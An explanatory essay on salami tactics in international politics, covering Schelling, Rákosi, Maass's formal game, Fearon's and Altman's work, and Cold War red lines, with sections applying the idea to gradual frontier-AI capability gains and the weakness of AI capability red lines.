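# Salami tactics and small steps toward dangerous AI

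## What are salami tactics, and what would they mean for AI?

Salami tactics are a way of making a large gain through repeated small ones, each too small to justify a major response. The phrase comes from Hungarian party politics in the 1940s, and today it mostly describes how states take territory or influence from one another without starting a war. Some writers on AI also use it to describe how AI could become dangerously capable through a series of improvements that nobody thought worth stopping.

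The standard illustration of salami tactics comes from the economist Thomas Schelling (1966), in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. A parent tells a child not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which is not quite going in. If the parent allows that, he stands up, and he is no wetter than before. While the parent thinks about it, he starts wading at the same depth, then goes slightly deeper, arguing that he keeps coming back and so it averages out. Before long the parent is shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

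The parent had a rule, meant it, and could have enforced it at any time, but there was never a moment when enforcing it was obviously the right thing to do.

### Deterrence, red lines and faits accomplis

The parent was attempting deterrence, which means preventing an action by making someone expect to lose more than they gain from it. Schelling distinguished this from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act or undo what they have done. Compellence is usually harder, because whoever makes the threat has to start doing something unpleasant and keep it up until the other side gives way, whereas someone who deters can set up the threat and wait. Once the other side has made a small gain, a defender who wants to reverse it has to compel rather than deter. A parent can keep a child out of the water by standing there, but has to go in to fetch a child who is already swimming.

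A red line is a stated limit that is understood to bring a response if crossed. Altman and Miller, who study how states try to stop others from getting nuclear weapons, use the term for limits on nuclear capability that a country risks punishment for crossing. Their examples include enriching uranium, building a weapon and testing one, so even for a single danger, states can draw the line in several places.

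The usual way around a red line is the fait accompli, a change made without the other side's consent. The other side must then accept the change or make sacrifices to reverse it. Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, explained it with an armed criminal who meets a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet (brute force), demand it at gunpoint (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man will not attack him to get it back (a fait accompli). Altman reads Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as a similar bet that neither Ukraine nor NATO would fight to recover the peninsula. The bet makes sense only when the prize is limited. It requires no convincing threat beforehand, though a threat helps in keeping the prize afterwards.

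Altman's doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), treats whole crises as contests in which one side draws red lines and the other looks for gaps in them, taking as much as it can without openly firing on anyone.

A fait accompli can also be a single large move, such as Egypt's nationalisation of the Suez Canal in 1956, an example from an article in War on the Rocks. Salami tactics require several moves, or at least the prospect of more after the first.

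### Rákosi's slices

The name goes back to Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists after the Second World War. In the November 1945 election his party won 17 per cent of the vote, against 56 per cent for the Smallholders' Party. In *How we took over Hungary*, a lecture to a party training course, Rakosi (1952) described how the Communists reduced that majority by pressing the Smallholders to expel their own "reactionary" members a few at a time. After more than 40,000 workers demonstrated in March 1946, the Smallholders expelled 21 deputies by his count. The Orange Files' *The Second Hungarian Republic (1946–1949)* puts the number at 20 and says the party hoped the expulsions would pacify the left. More expulsions followed, and Rákosi said that he and his colleagues called this work salami tactics.

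The party approached property in the same way. It first asked for state control of the banks, and only later for nationalisation of the largest ones. It asked for the mines, then the big machine factories and foundries. The state took over industry in four or five phases over several years. Rákosi said the party kept its opening demands modest to stop his opponents from joining forces. For the same reason, it discussed its final aim, a dictatorship of the proletariat, only in internal meetings. Many party members had wanted to impose it at once in 1945, and he had to explain to them why they shouldn't.

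The security police were the one exception. Rákosi wanted the whole sausage there, as TIME put it in April 1952, and the party claimed the entire force from the first day.

Rákosi's account calls for some caution. He was addressing his own side after winning, and victors tend to remember their success as planned. The Soviet army was also in the country, which made armed resistance hopeless, so failing to see what was coming was not the only reason his opponents didn't fight back. He may not have coined the phrase, either. *Salami Tactics*, Popik's page on the expression's history, reproduces dictionary evidence that in June 1947 people in Budapest were already remarking that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami.

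### Maass's four features

Schelling took the idea from party politics and applied it to the Cold War, where the opponent is another state and the response to avoid is war. People used the phrase loosely for decades. In *Salami Tactics*, the political scientist Richard Maass (2021) tried to define it more precisely, as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence at an adversary's expense without provoking major retaliation.

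The first is an enduring rivalry, in which the same parties compete over time and each counts the other's gain as its own loss. The rivalry makes minor acts matter, and requiring one excludes isolated episodes such as China's recovery of Hong Kong. The second is the fait accompli, which might be a longer patrol route, a new fortification or an occupied strip of land. It reverses the two sides' roles, because the former defender must now start a confrontation to restore the old situation.

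The third feature is limited scope. Each loss has to be small enough that the rival would lose more by trying to recover it than by letting it go. An aggressor who misjudges how much the rival cares about the target provokes the retaliation it was trying to avoid. The last feature is the prospect of repetition. Maass does not require a master plan, because a government with broad ambitions may take each opening as it appears. Nor does the series have to succeed, since salami tactics are a policy and a first slice that the rival blocks still counts as an attempt. But a visible pattern makes the rival more sensitive to the next move. Maass also built a formal model of when a rival will accept such a loss.

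Maass later placed salami tactics within the "gray zone" in *Legal Deterrence by Denial* (2025). The gray zone is the range of aggressive acts that stay below the level of force that would traditionally justify a military response. The term is not used only for aggressors, since *Averting acute escalation in Russia's war against Ukraine* applies "salami-slicing" to the Western powers' conduct in that war.

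### Why small steps go unanswered

Schelling's explanation begins with the defender's commitment, which he argued is usually vague in its details. Sometimes the vagueness is deliberate. In the 1950s the American government announced that it might or might not respond to an attack on Quemoy, a small island held by the Chinese Nationalists, depending on whether the attack looked like part of an assault on Formosa (Taiwan). More often, nobody could define the commitment exactly even if they wanted to. Even carefully drafted contracts leave areas of doubt, and people who guard their rights jealously still overlook minor breaches because going to court costs too much. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken foreign soldiers wander over its border. So every commitment has a threshold below which it does not operate, and usually neither side can say where it is.

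A state might test the other side's response by stopping a convoy or flying over a border, ready to call it an accident. If the other side objects, the state apologises and has lost little. If nobody objects, the incident becomes a precedent, and the state does the same thing on a larger scale.

Salami tactics also work because the actions can form a continuous range, from minor trespasses to serious ones. Without a sharp break between the two, the defender has no clear point at which to stop ignoring them and respond. Each step is only slightly worse than the one the defender has just tolerated, so a strong response looks arbitrary and is hard for the defender to explain to allies or even to itself.

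A toy calculation shows how much a defender can lose through small steps. Suppose the defender loses ten units by responding and one unit by letting a step pass. If the defender considers only one step, responding is worse than letting it pass. But after twenty steps without a response, the defender has lost twenty units, twice the loss from responding. This result depends on the defender judging each step separately. A defender who expected all twenty steps would weigh a response against the full twenty units.

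Schelling thought the method could fail. The Soviet Union used it in Cuba for a long time before reaching a limit it apparently hadn't known about. He thought the Korean War may also have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the American threshold for responding. An unclear threshold is dangerous for the intruder too, especially when the defender has a reputation for occasionally reacting when it didn't have to.

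### From borders to AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind chatbots like ChatGPT. Developers keep replacing these models with better ones. Each new model is a step, meaning a single advance that people can judge on its own, as they might judge the seizure of an islet or an increase in uranium enrichment. Some people expect these steps to lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks.

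As AI becomes more capable, it may reach a danger point, a level of capability past which people could lose control of the system or one state could use it to dominate the others. These two dangers may begin at different levels. Nobody knows what those levels are or can be sure of recognising them when AI reaches them, and the danger may increase gradually rather than begin at a single point.

The AI risk institute MIRI explicitly makes the comparison with salami tactics in its essay *Refining MAIM* (2025). The essay examines Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the proposal that states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. One of its objections is that the speedup AI gives to AI research grows smoothly, so a rival could hardly ever show that a red line had been crossed. A commentary from West Point's Modern War Institute also questions the common assumption that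 great powers could identify the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived.

Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, also expects many small steps, and thinks they make war between the great powers less likely. He argues that if superintelligence emerges gradually and unevenly, no single moment will let one country impose its will on the rest, so no country will be tempted to strike first. He suggests the real danger may be a build-up of separate harms from increasingly powerful AI, such as a terrorist's engineered pathogen or a model that causes damage on its own, and his strategy centres on making society resilient to them. MIRI largely agrees that progress will be gradual, but counts this as a weakness in deterrence because it leaves a rival with no clear occasion to step in. Both could be right,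 since gradual progress could make war less likely while also weakening deterrence.

### Tactic and drift

AI might move toward the danger point without anyone using salami tactics, which require an opponent and someone who keeps each step small to get it past that opponent. Movement toward that point by small steps that no one planned as a tactic is drift. For example, a company might release a slightly better model because a competitor has just done so, or because a year's work produced only a slight improvement.

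One way to tell salami tactics from drift is to ask whether the actor would take a bigger step if it were sure that nobody would respond. Rákosi's impatient comrades would have taken the whole economy in 1945, but he held them back because of how others would react, so his small steps were tactical. A laboratory that would release the same model on the same day whoever was watching is drifting. The test is hard to apply from outside, because a rival government sees only a run of small advances and has to guess at the reasons. A developer or a state could also begin by drifting and later notice that small steps attract less attention.

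Schelling's explanation fits unplanned drift better than Maass's definition does. Vague commitments and a continuous range of actions make it hard to respond whether or not anyone is exploiting them. The parent on the bank has much the same problem with an absent-minded child as with a scheming one. The remedies may well differ, though. A threat works on someone who is already weighing the other side's reaction, but with drift there may be no plan to abandon, and perhaps no single person who could abandon it.

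In a border dispute, the state that loses the land is the one that would respond, but with AI, three parties might let a step pass without responding.

Rival states come closest to the classical case. They could respond to a step with sanctions or sabotage, but they would have to weigh the harm of one more model against the risk of conflict.

AI developers are a stranger case, because they are supposed to object to steps they take themselves. Several have published safety frameworks that define capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of ability at which the developer says it will add protections or stop. They serve as red lines, but each company sets its own and can change them.

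Governments and the public could respond through law, or by declining to buy and use the systems. They are roughly in the position of Schelling's parent, because they have already got used to each model by the time the next one is released.

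## When does a rival let a small gain stand?

Maass's rule is that each loss must be too small to be worth recovering, but it doesn't specify how small that is. He answered that question in the appendix to *Salami Tactics* with a formal game simple enough to work through by hand.

### A game in two moves

One state decides whether to carry out a fait accompli at its rival's expense. If it goes ahead, the rival either accepts the result or retaliates. Retaliation can mean war, sanctions or a blow against something else the state values. It harms both states and has some chance of restoring the old situation.

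| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| QS, QR | value of the existing situation to the state and to the rival |
| c | what the fait accompli costs the state to carry out |
| i | influence that the state gains and the rival loses |
| xS | further gains the state expects to follow |
| xR | further losses the rival fears will follow |
| r | what retaliation costs the rival |
| u | punishment that retaliation inflicts on the state |
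| v | probability that retaliation reverses the fait accompli |
| p | probability that the rival accepts |

If the state does nothing, it keeps QS and the rival keeps QR. If the state acts and the rival accepts, the state gets QS − c + i + xS and the rival gets QR − i − xR. If the rival retaliates, the state gets QS − c − u + (1 − v)(i + xS) and the rival gets QR − r − (1 − v)(i + xR).

It is easiest to start with the rival, who moves last. By accepting, it loses i + xR. By retaliating, it pays r and on average saves a fraction v of that loss. It therefore accepts when

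r > v(i + xR).

The state has to guess what the rival will do. If it puts the probability of acceptance at p, it should act when (1 − v(1 − p))(i + xS) > c + (1 − p)u. In words, the gains it expects to keep must exceed the cost of the operation plus the punishment it expects. If it is sure that the rival will accept, p is 1 and the condition shrinks to

i + xS > c.

These conditions set a minimum and a maximum for the gain. It has to be bigger than c − xS to be worth taking, and smaller than r/v − xR to escape retaliation. There is room between the two only if

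r > v(c + xR − xS).

Maass derives five conditions from this combined inequality. Salami tactics are most attractive when retaliation would do the rival itself a lot of harm (high r), retaliation would probably fail to reverse the step (low v), the step is easy to carry out (low c), the rival has little fear of further losses (low xR), and the state expects further gains (high xS).

The combined inequality is necessary but not sufficient. It doesn't contain i, so a state can satisfy it and still provoke retaliation by taking too much at once.

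### Eight units, at once or in slices

Suppose that r = 5, v = 0.6 and xR = 3. Suppose also that each operation costs the state 1 (c = 1) and that the state expects no later gains (xS = 0). The combined inequality holds, since 0.6 × (1 + 3 − 0) = 2.4, which is well below 5.

If the state takes 2 units, retaliation would save the rival 0.6 × (2 + 3) = 3.0 on average. That is less than the 5 the rival would lose by retaliating, so it accepts. If the state takes 8 units at once, retaliation would save 0.6 × (8 + 3) = 6.6 on average, which is more than 5, so the rival resists.

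Maass's game ends after one fait accompli, so repeating it extends his model and requires an assumption about how the rival's fear changes. Suppose xR rises by 1 after each step of 2 units.

| Step | Rival's fear (xR) | Expected saving from retaliation | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.0 | accepts |
| 2 | 4 | 3.6 | accepts |
| 3 | 5 | 4.2 | accepts |
| 4 | 6 | 4.8 | accepts |
| 5 | 7 | 5.4 | retaliates |

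After four steps the state has 8 units. Subtracting 1 unit for each operation leaves it 4 units ahead. If it had grabbed all 8 at once, the rival would have fought, and the state could expect to keep only 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 units. Subtracting 1 unit for the single operation would leave it 2.2 ahead at best, before any punishment.

The state could also make its fifth step smaller. With xR at 7, the rival would tolerate any step below about 1.3 units, which is slightly more than the cost of 1. The rival's fear then rises to 8 and it would tolerate at most about 0.3 units, which is less than the cost, so the state has no reason to continue. Growing suspicion therefore ends the series, but only after the state has taken about 9 units. If the rival's fear rose by 2 after each step instead of 1, it would resist the third full slice. If its fear never rose, the state could keep taking slices indefinitely.

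The example assumes that retaliation costs 5 whatever the size of the step, which is a large part of why small steps succeed. A rival with a response that cost 2 and worked just as often would have resisted the first step. The example also assumes that retaliation can undo only the latest step. If the rival could still recover everything it had lost so far, retaliating at the third step would save it 0.6 × (6 + 5) = 6.6, which is more than the cost of 5, so it would resist there. The state therefore has good reason to make each gain hard to undo before it attempts the next.

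### Florida and Crimea

Maass illustrates the five conditions with the American takeover of Spanish Florida between 1810 and 1819. Retaliation would have been very dangerous for Spain, because its American empire was breaking up and a war with the United States might have ended it. John Quincy Adams, the American secretary of state, exploited this fear in December 1818 by threatening to recognise the new Latin American republics. Spain also had little chance of reversing the American gains, because General Andrew Jackson had seized every remaining Spanish fort in Florida except St Augustine earlier that year.

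The operations required little of the United States. President Madison initially sent one agent to West Florida to encourage an uprising, and local rebels then captured the fort at Baton Rouge without any formal American military commitment. To calm Spain's fears of further losses, Madison and his successor Monroe blamed private adventurers and an officer who had exceeded his orders, and offered Spain a fixed border with its Mexican territory. Spain's fears were reasonable, since six years after agreeing to that border, Adams told the American minister in Mexico to try to move it.

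The Florida case doesn't really test the model, because Maass chose his cases for their close fit and did not examine disputes in which a state could have used salami tactics but chose not to. The history does make it plausible that leaders pay attention to the quantities in the model, even if they never write them down.

His other case, Russia's expansion into Georgia and Ukraine, shows that a state may act even when it expects retaliation. If p is 0, the state's condition becomes (1 − v)(i + xS) > c + u, so a valuable gain that the rival probably can't reverse may be worth the punishment. Annexing Crimea in 2014 secured Russia's naval base at Sevastopol and halted Ukraine's progress toward NATO membership. Russia could expect sanctions in response, but they were unlikely to make it give the peninsula back. By the end of 2015, Russia's prime minister had put their cost at more than $100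 billion, though Maass thinks President Putin probably expected a milder effect because oil prices had not yet fallen when Russia acted.

### When each gain makes the next one easier

In Maass's game the rival fears further losses, but the model does not show how a gain might weaken the rival for the next round. Losing territory often weakens a state in this way, since territory can provide soldiers, resources or a better position to attack from. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, included this effect in a game between two states that divide a territory over many periods.

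In each period one state, the taker, sets a new division of territory. The other, the defender, accepts it or goes to war, and a war eliminates the loser. The taker's chance of winning depends on the share it held in the previous period. A defender that fights immediately therefore fights at the old odds, while one that accepts will face a stronger taker next time. Both sides know this and can work out what will follow.

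Fearon found that even such a defender doesn't fight over the first slice if the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, the odds of winning change smoothly with territory, and neither state likes gambling for its own sake. The taker can then always find a demand that the defender would rather accept than fight over.

The simplest version, in which the taker's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, gives an exact size for the slice. Let k be the defender's cost of fighting a war (c2 in the paper), measured in units where holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1. Let δ be the weight that both states put on the next period compared with the present one, a number between 0 and 1. By accepting a slice, the defender can put off the war for a period, which saves it k(1 − δ). But a slice of size s reduces both what it holds now and its chance of winning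 later, and the total loss is s/(1 − δ). The largest slice that the defender will accept is the one that makes these equal:

s = k(1 − δ)².

The taker takes this much in every period until the defender has nothing left.

If territory had no effect on military strength, the taker would instead gain k(1 − δ) once and then stop. With k = 0.5 and δ = 0.9, that would be 5 per cent of the territory. When territory does affect strength, the defender has more to lose by giving way, so it tolerates slices of only 0.5 per cent, a tenth as large. But the taker gains a slice every period, so a defender that starts with half the territory loses all of it after 100 periods.

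Salami tactics can work even on a defender that adds up all the slices in advance. Fearon's defender does this and still gives way, because accepting one slice leaves it free to fight over the next, and the same reasoning applies each time.

The defender sometimes keeps part of the territory. If a small gain near an even split changes the odds of winning a great deal, which Fearon calls offence dominance, each concession weakens the defender more than proportionately and the larger state gradually absorbs the smaller one. If the odds are less sensitive to territory (defence dominance), the slicing stops at a stable division. With the same values of k and δ, and odds half as sensitive as in the simplest version, the taker stops at 60 per cent. The steady slicing in the simplest version depends on a rule that only the taker can make proposals. The results for offence and defence dominance hold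 under a much wider set of bargaining rules, as long as territory keeps moving in one direction.

A small gain can lead to war if it would shift power suddenly. Suppose the border runs along a river, and an army that crosses it can easily conquer the rest of the country. The taker might promise to stop at the far bank, but once there it would have a strong incentive to break the promise. A defender who cares enough about the future may therefore prefer to fight before giving up any ground. Fearon suggests that strategic territory such as the Golan Heights could have the same effect. War follows only if the taker is also dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than accept the present division permanently. Otherwise, the border can stay where it is. A defender may also resist when gains come only in lumps, as with an island that two states can't share, because the smallest available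 step may be more than it will accept.

Schelling thought small steps succeed partly because the defender cannot tell where to stop them. Fearon's result is more discouraging for defenders, because when change is smooth, even a defender who knows exactly what is happening may never reach a point where fighting is better than giving way once more.

The prediction of peace is less certain than the logic of slicing. Maass points out that the prediction can fail when the two states value the future differently, a limit that Chadefaux (2011) identified in *Bargaining over Power*. *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (Hastey 2020) also finds war more likely than earlier models suggested. In its model, a dissatisfied rising state may seize something after any shift in power, if seizing it is easy enough. An older theory of rising powers held that such a state would wait until it was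 nearly as strong as its rival.

### When the rival doesn't know how far the taker will go

In Fearon's model the defender knows what the taker wants, but real governments often have to guess. Powell (1996), in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement*, had 1930s Britain in mind when he considered a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state's aims are limited. The declining state would rather concede than fight if the aims are limited, but would rather fight if they are unlimited. In that case it should fight early, because it is getting weaker. But the earlier it stands firm, the greater the chance that it fights an unnecessary war. Powell found that the declining state generally makes a series of concessions.

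An invented example, much simpler than Powell's model, shows why waiting can be reasonable. Suppose the declining state would lose 10 units by fighting now, 14 by fighting next year, and 1 by making a concession. If it concedes, it loses 1 in total when the rising state's aims are limited and 15 when they are unlimited, because war then comes anyway. Conceding therefore has the smaller average loss as long as the chance of unlimited aims is below about 64 per cent, so the declining state might sensibly concede even if it thinks war next year is more likely than not.

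Fearon describes a related version that Powell drafted in 1995, in which the pace of demands and concessions is fixed. One state decides when to stop conceding and the other when to stop demanding. In Fearon's own game, by contrast, the taker can adjust each slice to the most the defender will tolerate.

If the defender lets the first step pass, the challenger may conclude that the defender is weak. Levine and Ohanian (2024) show in *When to Appease and When to Punish* that whether to let it pass depends on the circumstances. In their model, a challenger can make a small probing attack and then a larger one. The defender announces beforehand which attacks it will punish, though it can later back out if it accepts a penalty. Some challengers will make the first attack whatever the threat, and by waiting the defender can find out whether they will stop there.

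In one outcome of the model, the defender lets the first attack pass, but opportunistic challengers stay out because they believe the defender will punish a second attack. Levine and Ohanian treat this restraint as a sign of strength. In another outcome, a strong defender punishes the first attack to show that it is strong, so a defender who does nothing reveals that it is weak. Which outcome is best for the defender depends on its losses, including what it would lose by abandoning its commitment.

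Levine and Ohanian apply this to Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, which met little response. Turkey made no larger attack on Greece or the Greek part of the island over the next 49 years, so they class its aims as limited. They class Putin differently because Russia went on from Crimea and the Donbas to a full invasion of Ukraine. These labels are much easier to assign afterwards than at the time of the first attack, when a government has to choose its response without knowing which kind of challenger it faces.

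### Why take something instead of asking for it?

A state that wants a piece of territory could demand it under threat, and might then not have to seize it. Maass's game leaves out this option, since his state can only act or do nothing. Ahmer Tarar's 2016 model of the military fait accompli helps explain why a state might seize territory rather than demand it. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the tactic in that model results from a commitment problem, in which a state can't make a believable promise about what it will do later. If no bargain would hold, seizing the territory may be better than negotiating over it.

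Maass adds that a lack of information can also lead to a fait accompli in Tarar's model, as an alternative to going to war or accepting an ultimatum. His reservations about using it as a model of salami tactics are that the rival can only accept or fight, with no option such as sanctions, and that the model does not address the prospect of repeated seizures.

### One side's gain and the other's loss

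Maass's rivals count each other's gains as losses, so the same i appears in both sides' calculations. Fearon similarly assumes that every acre one state takes comes from the other, though a war leaves both worse off in total.

This is reasonable for a strip of land between rivals, but the rivals may still value it differently. In the worked example, the state takes a slice it values at 2. If the rival valued the same slice at 6, retaliation would save it 0.6 × (6 + 3) = 5.4, and it would resist a step the state thought was safe. Maass recognises this problem. All the quantities in his model, including the rival's fear, are estimates by the state's own leaders, so the model is better at explaining why they might try a step than at predicting what the rival will do.

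In the models, the rival also sees the step. It may be unsure what the other side wants or how far it will go, but it knows that something has changed and roughly how much it has lost. A rival that discovers a step only after several more have followed has missed the chance to respond while the step was new, and reversing the change may by then be much harder.

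## How often have small seizures worked, and which red lines invite them?

Maass's and Fearon's models explain why a rival might let a small gain stand, but they don't show how often rivals do. The best evidence on territory comes from the political scientist Dan Altman, who has compiled data on states' attempts to take land from one another since the First World War.

### Counting land grabs

Altman sorts territorial gains by the three methods in his example of the criminal and the wallet. An attempt to conquer a whole state, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, counts as brute force. Territory ceded under threat, such as Czechoslovakia's Sudetenland in 1938, counts as coercion. An attempt to conquer a small part of another state, or land grab, counts as a fait accompli.

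Altman (2017), in *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, counted 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. *Salami Tactics* puts the ratio of such seizures to coerced cessions at roughly nine to one, which implies only about a dozen cessions in that period. Scholars had mostly studied crises as contests of threats, and Altman argued that they were neglecting the usual way states gain territory.

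The ratio compares how many gains each method produced. It doesn't measure each method's success rate, because a failed threat leaves no cession to count. The coding is also based on how much land the state tried to take, which is an imperfect guide to what its leaders intended. A government that seized one province and was ready to fight for it would be coded the same way as one betting that nobody would fight.

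*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) found that attempts to conquer whole states have nearly died out since 1945, but seizures of small areas have continued. Before 1945, a state that wanted territory often started a war and then occupied a large region. Since then, states have more often taken a small region first and tried to avoid a war afterwards. They have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Earlier scholars thought conquest of all kinds had nearly died out, and they credited a norm that borders should not change by force. Such a norm should have reduced small seizures too, so Altman concludes that the constraint is on aggression likely to cause a war.

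Altman's book *Taking Territory* extends the data to 2024 and covers 175 attempts at conquest, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026). That total includes attempts of every size, so it doesn't show that states made 63 more land grabs after 2016. The book traces many seizures to concern for image, domestic politics or the ambitions of military officers. Such motives can lead two rivals to value the same place differently, for example when a president takes an empty reef to please voters.

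### How many seizures last

Another dataset tracks how victims responded to land grabs. In roughly a third of cases, the victim did not immediately try to reverse the loss. Most attempts at reversal succeeded.

These two findings imply that roughly a third to two-thirds of land grabs lasted, assuming that victims who held back at first did not recover the land later. Two-thirds of victims tried to reverse their loss, and more than half of them succeeded, so they undid more than a third of all seizures. If all of them had succeeded, only the third of seizures that victims did not contest would have lasted. Even two-thirds is a much lower success rate than the famous cases suggest.

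The victims who held back tended to do so when the territory wasn't vital and when waiting might bring a larger settlement or free them to deal with a more pressing threat. Attempts to reverse a seizure usually worked because the state that took the land had miscalculated. It had planned to take the land without losing much, so it tended to give the land up when it found that the victim cared more than expected and that it had less support from other countries.

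Governments are more likely to try to reverse a seizure when they expect to succeed. In the terms of Maass's model, the chance of undoing a seizure was probably higher for the victims who tried than for the third who didn't, so the results of those attempts don't show that the other victims should have fought as well.

### How many lead to war

Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, or 28 without repeats, and found that only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands in 1982 provoked a war. No third party had fired a shot in the previous century to defend the victim of an island seizure. The Falklands had a small population and a tiny British garrison, so they looked much like the places that states usually take without a war. Argentina's military government expected Britain to protest and negotiate, but Britain sent a fleet and recovered the islands in ten weeks.

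Islands may be unusually safe to seize, because the two armies don't share a front along which fighting can spread. The Dickey Center credits Altman with showing that, across all kinds of territory, miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945. This is consistent with the record for islands, because wars between states are so rare that even a small share of seizures going wrong can account for a large share of the wars.

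Nuclear weapons have not removed the risk that a small seizure will lead to war. As of 2018, Altman counted two occasions on which nuclear powers had fought each other, both over small pieces of land. Chinese and Soviet troops clashed in 1969 over Zhenbao, an island in a border river. In 1999, India fought to expel Pakistani forces that had occupied mountain posts near Kargil in Kashmir. Altman thinks a war with Russia or China would most likely start with a miscalculated fait accompli, in which one side seizes something and wrongly expects the other to let it go.

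Most of these land grabs were single events, though, not slices in a series. His data contain only a handful of cases since 1918 in which one state repeatedly took territory from another in peacetime:

- Germany in the 1930s
- Bolivia and Paraguay in the 1930s
- Japan and the Soviet Union in the 1930s
- India and China, especially from 1959 to 1962
- Vietnam and Cambodia from 1975 to 1979
- Ecuador and Peru over many decades
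- several states in the Spratly Islands, also over decades

All of these disputes except the one in the Spratlys involved a war or a major battle, and the Spratly claimants have had smaller clashes. In Fearon's model, a patient state can absorb its neighbour slice by slice without a fight, but it is hard to find a state in this short list that did so. The disputes better fit the worked example, in which each slice makes the rival more afraid of the next until it resists. Seven disputes are too few to prove this, and the slicing did not always cause the fighting. Bolivia and Paraguay, for instance, were both pushing outposts into the same thinly settled region.

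### Four weaknesses in a red line

In his doctoral thesis, Altman argued that a red line is especially vulnerable to a fait accompli if it is arbitrary, imprecise, unverifiable or incomplete. These weaknesses are all types of grey area, and a line may have each to a greater or lesser degree. He tested the theory on the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and events from these crises can illustrate all four weaknesses.

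Arbitrary lines are the natural target for salami tactics, because a defender can often find a good reason to allow one more small crossing. A line is arbitrary when nothing sets it apart from the points just before and after it. Both sides can recognize a coastline or the first shot as a line without any announcement, but not a distance at sea. When President Kennedy ordered a naval quarantine of Cuba, the US Navy drew its line as an arc 500 nautical miles from the island's eastern tip. A ship one mile inside the arc was no more dangerous than a ship one mile outside it. Kennedy let the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* sail on after the Navy had hailed it, and he had a good reason, since a tanker was not bringing missiles.

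When a red line is imprecise, the two sides can disagree about which acts cross it. In September 1962, Kennedy warned that the gravest issues would arise if he found offensive ground-to-ground missiles or any other significant offensive capability in Cuba. Moscow replied a week later that the weapons it was sending were purely defensive. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was still describing the missiles that way when he wrote to Kennedy on 26 October. The argument didn't help him much, because Kennedy had named ground-to-ground missiles in his warning and could treat their arrival as a violation whatever Khrushchev called them.

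Even a precise line is little use if it is unverifiable, meaning the defender can't tell whether the other side has crossed it. Kennedy's warning also covered an organised Soviet combat force in Cuba. The Soviet Union eventually had about 41,000 troops there, far more than American intelligence estimated. The missiles arrived in secret too, and Kennedy could respond only after an American spy plane photographed a launch site in mid-October.

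An incomplete red line blocks one way of making a gain but leaves another open. The Western powers had troops in their sectors of Berlin, and a Soviet attack on those troops would probably have meant war. Long's *How to Beat a Blockade* recounts how Stalin instead closed the road, rail and water routes to the sectors. To reopen them by force, the Western powers would have had to send an armed convoy and perhaps shoot first. But Stalin's blockade was also incomplete, because it left the air open. The Western powers flew in food and coal along three corridors that the Soviet Union had accepted in 1945, and Stalin could stop them only by firing on unarmed aircraft. He didn't, and he lifted the blockade in May 1949.

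Both Soviet attempts failed, even though the red lines they faced had gaps. Khrushchev withdrew his missiles from Cuba, and in return the United States promised not to invade the island and secretly agreed to remove missiles from Turkey. Schelling used Soviet policy in Cuba as his example of small steps that went too far. A weak red line makes a fait accompli more tempting, but the state that attempts one can still misjudge how its rival will react.

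A limit on AI capability could have all four weaknesses. Suppose governments agreed that nobody should train a model that scored above 80 per cent on some test. The number would be arbitrary, developers could disagree about how to run the test, outsiders might never learn the result, and a model could become more dangerous in ways the test didn't measure.

### Do grey areas really attract seizures?

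Altman measured two kinds of territorial grey area: islands awkwardly placed between the core territories of two states, and stretches of border whose position is ambiguous. Two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted one or the other. He found that a state can make gains in these places with less risk of war, which makes an attempt more likely.

The strength of this evidence depends on how common grey areas are. If they made up a tenth of the places a state might plausibly seize but attracted two-thirds of the seizures, each grey area would be 18 times as likely to be a target as a place with a clear owner. If they made up half of the places and attracted the same share of seizures, each would be only twice as likely. Most borders are not ambiguous, so the true effect is probably large.

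Another possible explanation is that a government may seize a disputed island because it believes the island is its own, and it might do so even if the other side had drawn a perfectly clear line. Ambiguous ownership gives a state both a motive to act and a chance of getting away with it, and it is hard to tell from a count of seizures which of the two led the state to act.

Even clear red lines can fail. In *When Redlines Fail*, written as Russian troops were massing on Ukraine's border, Altman and Powers (2022) warned that an adversary can simply ignore a red line. They did not think the United States should stop drawing them. Altman's study of the Cuban crisis suggests that a government should be clear about what it forbids but can stay vague about the punishment, as Kennedy did when he spoke of the gravest issues. It also suggests that a violation can give the defender some temporary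 leverage, because the state that has just crossed the line fears retaliation. A defender that moves quickly can offer restraint in exchange for concessions.

### How the United States took Florida

All five conditions that favour salami tactics in Maass's model were present in Spanish Florida, as the previous section described. The United States used them in a series of steps, one of which went badly.

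President Jefferson first tried to buy West Florida. He then claimed that it had come with the Louisiana Purchase, but France, which had sold Louisiana, wouldn't support him. Before the rising at Baton Rouge in September 1810, his successor, Madison, had the governor of Mississippi prepare militia to occupy the area if Spanish rule broke down. Within about a month of the rebels capturing the fort there, Madison announced the annexation of the district, blaming a crisis that had overturned Spanish authority.

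East Florida was harder to take. In 1811 Madison sent an agent, George Mathews, who gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians called the "Patriots". They seized the town of Fernandina and Amelia Island in March 1812. Britain protested, and Madison disavowed Mathews. But he told the governor of Georgia not to force the Patriots to hand the land back to Spain, and later gave him a pretext for delaying its return. Spain eventually recovered the island, so the seizure produced no lasting gain.

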